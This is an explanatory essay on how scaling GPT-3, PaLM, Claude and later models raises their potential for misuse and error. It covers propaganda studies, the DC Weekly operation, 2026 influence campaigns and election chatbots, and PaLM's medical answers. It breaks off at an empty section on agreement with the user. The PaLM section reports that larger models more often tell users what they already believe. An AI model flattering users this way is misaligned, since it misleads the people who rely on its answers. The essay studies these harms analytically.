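# How the growing abilities of GPT-3, PaLM, Claude and later language models widen their potential for societal harm

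## What capability means, how it grows with scale, and what counts as harm

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, and if it predicts text well enough, it can also compose text, answer questions and follow instructions. Between 2020 and 2026, these programs went from writing passable news articles to answering medical questions, and then to doing expert work in software and research. The abilities that make them useful can also produce harmful, misleading or biased content, either by accident or because a user wants it. It is still unclear how closely the potential for harm follows usefulness, and the question is hard to settle because studies of harm measure quite different things.

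Most of the evidence comes from three families of models. OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) puts that at ten times the size of any earlier model of its type. Google followed in 2022 with PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, and trained versions with 8 billion and 62 billion for comparison. Claude is made by Anthropic, which several of GPT-3's developers had joined by 2022. Anthropic released it widely as a chat assistant on 14 March 2023 (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). Fable 5, which Anthropic said exceeded all its earlier releases, came out on 9 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Its successor, Fable 5.2, followed on 9 November 2026.

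### Training and scale

Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. They then adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeat this for all the text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia.

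The resulting model only predicts text. It may follow a bare question with an answer or with three more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. Brown and colleagues worked around this by putting examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. For instance, a prompt might contain several sums with their answers, then a sum without one. In these tests, the pattern in the prompt was enough to set the task without changing any of the model's parameters.

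Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. One common form, instruction tuning, trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses. Developers also use post-training to make a model decline certain requests. Much of what people notice about a chatbot, including its politeness and refusals, comes from this stage, so two models of the same size can behave very differently.

Scale, which mainly concerns pre-training, is the number of parameters and the amount of data and computation. Increasing only one of the three soon brings diminishing returns.

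### The scaling law

Researchers judge pre-training by the loss, L, which is the model's average prediction error on text outside its training data. For each token they take the probability that the model gave to the token which really came next and compute the negative of its natural logarithm; the loss is the average of these numbers. A perfect predictor would score zero. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along a regular curve:

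L = a·C^(−b)

Here C is the computation used in training, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to their results. They found b to be about 0.05 when computation is spent most efficiently. Ten times the computation then cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A hundred times the computation cuts it by about 21 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the computation.

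A loss of 2.0 means that the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 13.5 per cent. Ten times the computation lowers the loss to 1.78 and raises that probability to about 17 per cent.

These returns look poor, but the law was valuable because it was regular. Brown and colleagues extended the curve by another factor of 100 in computation with GPT-3 and its smaller versions, and saw only small deviations from it. A company could therefore estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to use most of any extra computation to make models larger. For ten times the computation, they recommended about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to that advice.

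The scaling law is a fit to data, without a proof. Loss can't fall to zero because nobody can predict every next word of a text, so a common version of the law adds a constant, L∞, for the minimum loss: L = L∞ + A·C^(−α). The slope also varies between experimental set-ups, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a "local empirical model".

### The sudden appearance of skills

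Models with a lower loss do better on many tasks, on average, but a developer cannot tell from the loss which tasks will improve. Three-digit addition in GPT-3 is a well-known example. Brown and colleagues gave the full model and seven smaller ones 2,000 random sums of two numbers below 1,000, with fifty worked examples in the prompt, and counted an answer only if every digit was right. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Memorised answers explain little of this. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 problems, and the wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a 1, which suggests the model was calculating and made a mistake.

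*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By that definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

A model's loss can fall smoothly while its skill at arithmetic jumps suddenly, because arithmetic makes up a tiny share of all text. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compared this with the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day. They also cited DeepMind's model Gopher, which was tested on multiple-choice questions where guessing earns 25 per cent. Versions with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60. The researchers had no systematic count, but in their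 experience such jumps happen in a minority of tasks and are not especially rare.

Some of the suddenness may come from how answers are marked. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that it comes from the researcher's choice of metric rather than from any fundamental change in the model. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p³. If p rises from 20 to 43 to 93 per cent, the share of correct answers rises from 0.8 to 8 to 80 per cent, so a much steadier improvement looks like a leap. A graph from Schaeffer and colleagues, reprinted in the Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), shows the same pattern in real results for four-digit addition. Scores jump when only exact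 answers count, but improve more gradually and predictably when the metric is how far each answer is from the correct one.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) still found a tipping point when it added continuous measures, such as the probability the model gave to the correct option, to the usual right-or-wrong marking. It tested models at successive points in their training on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and on every measure they improved only once the training loss had dropped below a certain level. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another explanation for sudden gains, which is that larger models make better use of examples in the prompt and gain more from instruction tuning. In that case, a skill might seem to appear suddenly when the model had only become better, at a predictable rate, at using the guidance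 it was given.

This dispute matters less for the study of harm than it may seem. Nobody denies that the largest GPT-3 model could add three-digit numbers and that the next largest mostly could not. Many uses, good and bad, also require exact answers. A program with one error may not run, and a slightly wrong dose may be dangerous. A sudden rise in exact answers is therefore a sudden change in what a model can be used for, even if some finer measure had been rising gradually. The finer measure would help with forecasting, but only if somebody knew in advance to track it, and there is no measure at all for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

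### Predictable progress and unpredictable consequences

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that because general performance is predictable, a developer can work out what an improvement will cost and weigh that against the likely return. This makes it easier to justify spending millions of dollars on a single model, and scientific interest and prestige add to the incentive. But the developer cannot know beforehand which particular abilities the model will have, so models reach the public before anyone, including their makers, fully knows what they can do. As evidence of the pressure to build, Ganguli and colleagues pointed to a burst of models of similar size that organisations in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea developed about a year after GPT-3.

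The paper describes other sources of surprise besides skills that appear suddenly. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone asks for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players discovered that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to more or less the whole of GPT-3 through the game. Answers to the same question also vary. Some harmful tendencies can grow along with useful abilities, as racial bias and toxic text did in the paper's experiments.

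The argument gives good reasons to expect that companies will release models they do not fully understand, but it does not show that the unknown abilities are mostly dangerous. An unforeseen ability may just as well be beneficial. The claim that predictability drives investment is also plausible but unproven. The burst of new models is consistent with it, but companies might have copied GPT-3 simply because it was impressive. The practical advice from Ganguli and colleagues is sound either way. They urged developers to practise "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour before the public can, and asked for evaluations that search for new abilities instead of only scoring known ones.

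### Harmful, misleading and biased content

Harmful content is text that can injure people or help someone else injure them, such as working instructions for breaking into a hospital's computers. Misleading content gives the reader a false belief. In one conversation that Ganguli and colleagues printed, an AI assistant listed embarrassing failures of earlier AI systems, got the details wrong, and gave more misleading answers when asked if it was sure. Biased content treats people or groups differently without good reason, as when a model writes warmer job references for men than for women with the same record. These categories overlap, since a biased reference also misleads the employer who reads it.

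Harms also differ by intent. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm, while unintended harm is harm that nobody wanted. The same false paragraph about a vaccine could be an example of either. It is disinformation if a propagandist has a model write it and spreads it to deceive people, and misinformation if the model produces it by mistake when a worried parent asks an honest question.

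This affects whether we should expect harm to grow with ability. A more capable model is a better tool for the propagandist. It should make fewer mistakes when the parent uses it, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, and the parent may have stopped checking by then. Progress can therefore make misuse worse and accidental errors rarer in the same model. Developers can't always remove the dangerous abilities and keep the rest, because many abilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both helpful and harmful ends. For example, finding a flaw in software is the first step towards both repairing it and attacking it.

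### Capability, default behaviour and realised harm

Capability is what a model can do when prompted well. Default behaviour is what it does in ordinary use, with its safeguards on and nobody trying to misuse it. Safeguards are measures against harmful use or output, such as refusals, filters and restricted access. Realised harm is damage that has occurred. Studying one of these is not enough to determine the other two. For example, a model might be able to write a convincing fraudulent email, but refuse to do so for nearly everyone who asks, and never have cost anybody money.

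Capability is hard to measure because scores depend on the prompt. GPT-3 scored 80 per cent on three-digit addition when the prompt included fifty worked examples, 65.5 per cent with one example and 34.2 per cent with none. Adding examples does not always raise the score. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2 per cent with no examples, 72.5 with one and 86.4 with several. So although a good result shows that a model has an ability, a bad one may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. This is a particular problem for dangerous abilities, since someone determined to misuse a model may put more work into the prompt than the testers did.

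Developers can deliberately make a model do less by default than it is capable of. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* warns that people could misuse the model's abilities for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons, so safeguards pass many requests on those subjects to less capable models. Approved organisations can use the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A cybersecurity score for Mythos is therefore evidence about the model's capability but a poor guide to what an ordinary Fable customer would get.

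Realised harm depends on many factors outside the model: how many people use it, whether any of them want to do damage, what other tools they have, and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Establishing that harm has occurred takes separate evidence, such as hospital reports or records of attacks, and ideally a comparison with what would have happened without the model. Even careful writers mix realised harm with capability. Ganguli and colleagues, listing harm that deployed models had already caused, included Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which produced hateful language in public, but also findings that language models can memorise personal information and aid disinformation campaigns, which concerned only what models could do. Tay also dates from 2016, four years before GPT-3, and was far less capable. It caused harm because it was released before anyone had scrutinised it properly.

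## GPT-3: news articles, public information and propaganda

Before GPT-3, a language model could usually do only the task it was trained for, and a new task required thousands of labelled examples and more training. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from the prompt alone. After seeing one corrected sentence, it changed "The patient was died" to "The patient died". When told that to "screeg" something means to swing a sword at it, it wrote a sentence that began "We screeghed at each other". Brown and colleagues also tested it on general-knowledge questions, which it had to answer without looking anything up. With examples in the prompt, it got 71.2 per cent right, at least as good as any model trained specially for that test.

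The model could also write fluent paragraphs, but its fluent writing was not always accurate. In the grammar test, it rewrote a clumsy sentence about renting a house cheap and left out the word "cheap", which changed the meaning.

Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 had "the potential to advance both the beneficial and harmful applications of language models". They list code completion, grammar help and better search results among the beneficial uses, and misinformation, spam, fraudulent essays and phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords) among the harmful ones. Many of these harmful uses had required people who could write well enough, and a fluent model would lower that barrier. They concentrate on the harms to encourage research on them, but add that the harms are not necessarily greater than the benefits.

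### The news experiment

To test how well GPT-3 could imitate journalism, Brown and colleagues gave models of eight sizes the title and subtitle of a news story and had each write an article of about 200 words. Members of the American public then judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. They could also answer "I don't know", but the researchers calculated accuracy from the definite answers only, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. For comparison, some participants judged articles from a deliberately bad model, a small one that wrote without a title and with extra randomness in its word choice.

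| Model that wrote the articles | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% |

Readers' accuracy declines unevenly as the models grow, without a sudden change like the jump in three-digit addition. Accuracy was higher for the model with 760 million parameters than for one half its size, and it was nearly the same at 6.7 billion parameters as at 350 million. For the full GPT-3, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 49 to 54 per cent, so readers may have done no better than chance. They also spent more time on the larger models' articles, so haste doesn't explain their lower accuracy.

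Earlier research had found that people spot machine text more easily in longer passages, so Brown and colleagues also tested longer articles. They took 12 world news stories from Reuters and had GPT-3 write versions averaging 498 words. About 80 people judged them, and their accuracy was again 52 per cent. Another group of about 80 was 88 per cent accurate on articles by the bad model.

Detection rates varied widely between articles. Sixty-one per cent of readers identified the easiest one as machine-written. It was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's choice of clothes for award ceremonies, and it repeated "You can change your mind" several times in a row. Only 12 per cent identified the hardest, about a split in the United Methodist Church. That article wrongly reports that about a tenth of the members left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, which actually merged with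 the Methodists that year. GPT-3 had no access to the facts behind the headline and had to make up the details, but most readers don't know enough church history to notice.

The experiment measured whether people could tell if a person or a machine wrote an article, not whether they believed it. Participants also knew that some articles were machine-written, so they were probably more suspicious than ordinary news readers. The result is good evidence of GPT-3's capability but shows little about how much damage a propagandist could do with it.

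### The forecast of 2020

Brown and colleagues also considered who might misuse such a model. They monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation tactics, malicious software and computer fraud. Discussion of misuse increased in the spring of 2019, after OpenAI released GPT-2, but it rose and fell with press coverage. The researchers saw few experiments afterwards and no successful ones.

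Well-funded groups, such as those that work for governments, don't plan their operations on open forums, so the researchers consulted professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had seen no discernible change in these groups' operations since GPT-2. They thought that language models might not be worth a large investment yet, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models produced much better text than existing methods, and techniques for controlling what the models wrote about were at a very early stage.

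Unreliability was another obstacle. Suppose a disinformation bot produces 10,000 posts a day, of which 99 per cent are sensible and the rest gibberish. Nobody has to write the posts, but somebody still has to read them all to remove the hundred or so bad ones. Brown and colleagues concluded that this need for a human filter limited how far an operation could grow. They suspected that researchers would eventually make models consistent and steerable enough to attract more interest from malicious users, but gave no date.

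### Tests on readers

Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, describe an experiment by Spitale and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3 wrote true and false tweets on subjects such as vaccine safety and climate change. The 697 participants, in five English-speaking countries, read these alongside tweets by real Twitter users and could not tell which were GPT-3's. They were slightly worse at recognising falsehoods when GPT-3 had written them, scoring 0.89, against 0.92 for false tweets by people. GPT-3's true tweets, however, were easier to understand than the true tweets by people.

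The same skill helped both health agencies and propagandists. The gain for propagandists was small, however, and most participants still recognised most of the false tweets. GPT-3 also fulfilled only 80 of 102 requests for disinformation, compared with 99 of 101 for accurate tweets, so a propagandist would have had to discard or redo about a fifth of the work.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared GPT-3 with professional propagandists. They started with six short English articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. Each article made a specific claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as models of style, then had it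 write three articles.

In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each read articles on two of the six topics and also gave an opinion on the other four claims without reading anything about them. Agreement with a claim was 24.4 per cent among people who had read no article on it, 47.4 per cent among those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent among those who had read GPT-3's version. The original propaganda thus raised agreement by 23 percentage points and GPT-3's version raised it by 19. The results were fairly consistent across political and social groups.

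A little human help made GPT-3's articles about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of the 18 articles failed to make the intended claim, and when the researchers left those out, agreement rose to 45.6 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the figure for the original. When they instead kept all the articles but rewrote the prompt in better English, agreement was 46.4 per cent. With the better prompt and only the best of the three articles on each topic, it reached 52.7 per cent. This last figure overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because the researchers picked the best articles by looking at how readers had responded, while a propagandist would have to guess which ones would work.

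These results weaken the argument that the need for human filtering would limit misuse. Someone posting thousands of messages a day may not be able to check them all, but they could read 18 short articles and discard two in about an hour. However, the survey gave GPT-3 favourable conditions. People read the article and answered questions about it in the same survey, which included nothing that contradicted the article's claim. Many of them probably had no firm view beforehand. In ordinary life, they would also have had to come across the article and choose to read it. The original propaganda was also a modest standard for comparison, as only 38.7 per cent of respondents found it trustworthy.

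### DC Weekly

The best evidence of GPT-3's effect on a real propaganda campaign comes from DC Weekly, a website that looked like an American news outlet but whose journalists did not exist. In December 2023 the BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina, revealed that the site belonged to a covert Russian influence operation. It helped to hide the origin of false stories by passing them through seemingly independent outlets. More than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, went through DC Weekly. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts.

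DC Weekly surrounded its invented scandals with ordinary news, because a site with only scandals would look suspicious. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines how the site's operators produced the ordinary news. The researchers had downloaded the site's archive before it was exposed, and they analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023.

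Until 20 September, the operators copied their news almost word for word from a few partisan outlets, chiefly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, often changing little more than the outlet's name to their own. From that day the wording was new, and searches for phrases from the articles found no match elsewhere. The facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published the same day, now largely by Fox News and Russian state media.

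Mistakes on the site revealed how the new method worked. One article informed readers that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" and did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News. Others ended with notes about the instructions the model had received, such as to be cynical about NATO and the American government or to favour Republicans. Some included a score, typically with an explanation of why the story was important, so the operators were apparently using the model to help choose articles as well as to rewrite them. (OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by then, and the model may have been one of those, since the name comes from its own text.)

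After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared the new rate with the busier part of the earlier period, because output had fallen sharply in the two months before the change and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase. The increase is a little odd, because copying an article is less work than having a model rewrite it. Output may have grown because automatic scoring sped up the choice of stories, and because the operators could now use mainstream and Russian-language sources whose tone or language had made them unsuitable for copying.

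To measure the range of subjects, the researchers used a statistical method that finds groups of words which tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. It gives every article a set of proportions, one for each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of these proportions:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share of the article that belongs to the first topic, and so on. Entropy is zero for an article entirely about one topic and grows as the article spreads more evenly over several. The average was 0.29 before the switch and 0.45 after it. If an article had only two topics and the logarithms are natural, this would be a change from about a 92–8 split to an 83–17 split. The average rose whatever number of topics the researchers chose, from 4 to 48.

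This is weaker evidence of a broader news site than it first seems, because the researchers averaged the entropy of individual articles, which measures how mixed a typical article was. A site that ran one article on each of 28 subjects would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence of breadth, and a separate test found a shift in emphasis. An automatic classifier scored articles from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned guns and whether they mentioned crime. From June to October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October would explain some of the increase, but both scores were still clearly higher after the researchers allowed for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

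To check whether the articles got worse as their number grew, Wack and colleagues took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the website equally credible in both cases. The survey did not cover articles on other subjects, and its twenty articles are a tiny part of the archive.

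The study's basic weakness is that it follows one site before and after one change. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators might have hired people, received more money or set a new strategy in the same month. The researchers had no similar site without AI for comparison, and they could not see what the articles cost. Because the method changed suddenly on a known date, the model probably contributed to the growth, but the study doesn't show how much of the 2.4-fold increase it caused.

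Machine-written articles also became more common on other news sites. According to Williams and colleagues, one survey found that their number rose by 57 per cent on mainstream sites and 474 per cent on disinformation sites between January 2022 and May 2023. After the BBC's report, the operation behind DC Weekly lost that website but could quickly replace it, and several new sites using the same methods appeared under names suggesting other American cities.

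### Newer models and the price of a campaign

Williams and colleagues tested 13 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama 3 (April 2024), as tools for an entire election disinformation campaign. They used 2,200 prompts to request news articles, profiles for fake social media accounts, posts and replies. Some of this content was to spread false information about how to vote in a particular British town, and some was to make false accusations against members of parliament. The researchers used no tricks to get round the models' safeguards.

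Older models were often too poor to be useful. The five oldest produced 83.5 per cent of all the answers that were incoherent or missed the point of the request without openly refusing it. Newer models mostly did what was asked, and only three of the 13 models openly refused more than a tenth of the prompts in any part of the test. All three refused more often when asked to write as someone right-wing. Two of them, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, also refused some of the 50 harmless questions about elections that the researchers included for comparison.

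In the second part of the study, 2,340 people in Britain read texts, half written by people and half by language models, and guessed which were which. They judged Llama 3's text to be human 62 per cent of the time and that of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro 59 per cent of the time, both higher than the rate for text that people had written. GPT-2 and another model from 2019 did worst, and newer models generally seemed more human (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). Size mattered less, as some models small enough to run on a home computer came close to much larger ones. Lies about local voting arrangements were less convincing than lies about politicians. So models kept getting better at writing text that passes for human, the ability Brown and colleagues measured in 2020, although the study did not test Claude and all the models it tested are now more than two years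 old.

Williams and colleagues estimated that Gemini could write ten articles a day for 30 cents a month, and that Llama 3 on a rented computer could do it for $9. At the rate of one Chinese content service, about $15 an article, the same number would cost roughly $4,500. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week. Its material reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, but researchers still disagree about whether it had any effect. The AI estimates cover only writing the articles, and a campaign must also find readers and build accounts that platforms don't delete.

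Refusals can't easily solve this problem because many of the prompts look innocent on their own. A novelist or a teacher, for example, might also ask for the profile of a left-wing resident of some town. Williams and colleagues doubted that safeguards inside the model would ever be enough, and thought it more promising for companies to look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

### Influence operations in 2026

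OpenAI looks for such patterns and publishes some of what it finds. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, released on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign and an Iranian one.

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to invent seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in small and medium-sized outlets in several parts of the world, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill, a Clemson researcher who worked on the DC Weekly study, said the articles read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. This goes further than DC Weekly, whose operators had to build their own outlet, because these articles got past real editors.

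The Russian campaign, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", was less dependent on AI. Its operators ran a supposed research institute in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, writes that they recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the institute published seems to have been these employees' own research. The operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but they used it mainly for reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The same article notes that OpenAI rated this campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. If so, people did most of the public work in the operation that OpenAI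 took most seriously.

Reports like this are good evidence that misuse happens, but they don't reliably show how common it is. OpenAI sees only its own customers, decides what to publish and has an interest in appearing vigilant. Some of the evidence that the operations succeeded comes from what the operators told their superiors, and they had good reason to exaggerate.

### The 2026 midterm elections

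By the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, almost anyone could produce convincing text, pictures and video. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million. The figure for the 2024 election was $50,000. One advertisement showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. The project thought its total was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect.

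Yet this did not lead to any well-known case of mass deception before the vote. In a field report, Harvard's Ash Center found that as of late October no deepfake, meaning a realistic fake recording or image, stood out for significantly misleading a particular group of voters. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, quotes the finding and admits to having expected worse. The previous election had been similar. In January 2024 a magician from New Orleans faked President Biden's voice for robocalls in 20 minutes for $1, but PolitiFact said this stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the site that AI had not driven two of the biggest falsehoods of that autumn, about immigrants eating pets and federal aid after hurricanes.

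The Ash Center's finding makes it unlikely that deepfakes had a spectacular success, at least up to the last days of the campaign. It is less informative about language models. Journalists can find and expose a fake video of a candidate, but they may never report on thousands of slanted articles and comments. Such text may also have no effect, and nobody has measured whether it does.

Language models also answered voters' questions about elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information on the election. More people came across AI without looking for it, and in a survey that Xinhua cites, about two in five had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. Bode and Groome also describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who tested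 chatbots and search summaries with questions about when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Accuracy was mostly about 92 to 95 per cent, with worse results in Spanish.

That is a great improvement on GPT-3, which made up its news from a headline. But about one answer in every 12 to 20 is still wrong, on matters where a mistake can lose somebody their vote. Kotran suggests that chatbots may still improve public debate, because they draw on better sources than a social media feed does. This is plausible for people who would otherwise scroll through a feed, but less so for those who would check the election office's website.

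The safeguards were uneven. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that popular chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. In October the institute repeated its spring tests of six image generators, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported real improvement at only one company.

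### How the forecast held up

Brown and colleagues were right about the direction of events, though their forecast was hard to get wrong because they said only that it would happen "eventually". They were also right that the cause would be better control over what models write. The operators of DC Weekly wanted a model that would keep to a chosen slant and help select stories, the kind of control the analysts had found lacking in 2020. By September 2023 that control was good enough for a working propaganda site.

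The forecast overestimated the importance of human filtering. DC Weekly's operators published articles with instructions to the model still attached, and the site remained useful to them. Such errors matter less to them than to a newspaper, because their site only has to look busy to a passing reader. The mistakes helped researchers work out what was going on more than they held the operation back.

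The 2020 paper also treated good writing as the main constraint, but later cases suggest that trust and attention are scarcer. DC Weekly's AI text served mostly as background for a few carefully made stories, which needed prominent people to repeat them. The Iranian operators had to win over editors, and the Russians in Latin America employed real researchers. A model can help with all of this, and can now write the letter to the editor as well as the article, but readers are still hard to win even when text takes almost no effort to produce. This is probably why the growth in misuse is much clearer than any measured effect on elections.

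The known cases are also a biased sample. OpenAI can close accounts on its own service, but it can't see what people do with models they download to their own computers. Williams and colleagues found that small downloadable models wrote almost as convincingly as large commercial ones. Researchers caught DC Weekly using AI partly because its operators left the model's notes on the page. A more careful operator with a private model would leave no such notes and would have no account to ban.

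## PaLM: medical answers, flattery and common misconceptions

Google's PaLM is a good model for studying whether people get true answers from language models, because researchers tested it at several sizes on medical knowledge, flattery and questions that larger models tend to get wrong. The larger versions were much better at medicine, but also more likely to tell users what they already believed.

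### Medical examinations

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, put together seven sets of medical questions. Four are multiple-choice and cover US licensing-style exams, Indian medical entrance exams, medical research, and clinical topics from a general-knowledge test. The other three contain questions from the public that need written answers. The researchers compiled one of these sets themselves, from 3,173 questions that people commonly search online.

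They mostly tested Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM. The largest one answered 67.6 per cent of the licensing-style questions correctly, where guessing would score 25 per cent. A much smaller model trained only on biomedical text had set the previous record of 50.3 per cent. Flan-PaLM scored 57.6 per cent on the Indian questions and 79.0 per cent on the research questions, where a single human rater had scored 78.0 per cent.

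Larger versions of PaLM did much better on the licensing-style questions. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM did barely better than guessing. Among the instruction-tuned versions, the largest beat the 62-billion-parameter one by more than 14 percentage points and the smallest by more than 24. Singhal and colleagues found little overlap between the questions and PaLM's training data, so memorised answers probably explain little of the difference.

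The researchers had the model reason through each question 11 times and took its most frequent answer, which added more than 7 points to its score on the licensing-style questions. Agreement between attempts also served as a rough measure of confidence. In another test, they used 41 attempts and withheld the answer to the 45 per cent of questions on which the attempts agreed least. Accuracy on the rest was 82.5 per cent. Out of 100 questions, such a system would answer 55 and get about 10 wrong, instead of answering all 100 and getting about 32 wrong, but it would also withhold about 22 correct answers.

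### Med-PaLM and its errors

Flan-PaLM did less well when it had to write an answer for a member of the public. Singhal and colleagues therefore made a medical version, Med-PaLM, using a method they call instruction prompt tuning. It keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains only a short series of numbers, which the model receives before the prompt as if they were extra text. Because there are so few numbers to adjust, a few examples of good answers are enough. Four clinicians from the United States and Britain helped choose the examples and write the instructions.

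The researchers then took 140 questions from the public and collected answers from Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians. Nine other clinicians rated the answers without knowing their source, and five people without medical training rated how helpful the answers were.

| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed with the scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
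| contained incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| left out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| contained information wrong or unsuitable for some group of patients | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| were helpful, according to laypeople | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Med-PaLM came close to the clinicians on most of these measures, but the tuning did not reduce errors. Raters found incorrect or inappropriate content in about 26 of its 140 answers, compared with two of the clinicians' answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuning taught the model to write in more detail, so it left out less but had more opportunities to be wrong. Med-PaLM gave only three or four more flawed answers than Flan-PaLM, a difference that could be due to chance, but the gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians is far too large for chance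 to explain.

The ratings of harm are more reassuring but more subjective, because raters had to imagine somebody acting on the answer and estimate what would happen. Only one clinician rated each answer. If the ratings are right, at least two thirds of the Med-PaLM answers with errors were harmless. Of the clinicians' own answers, 5.7 per cent were rated possibly harmful but only 1.4 per cent contained errors, so most of the possible harm must have come from something else, such as missing information. Asking raters about groups of patients is a very limited test of bias, since most of the 140 medical questions did not mention any particular group.

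Flan-PaLM's exam score was a poor guide to its safety. The model set a record on questions in the style of medical licensing exams, but it gave potentially harmful answers to almost a third of the public's questions. A small amount of further training cut that share to about 6% without making the model larger.

### Agreement with the user

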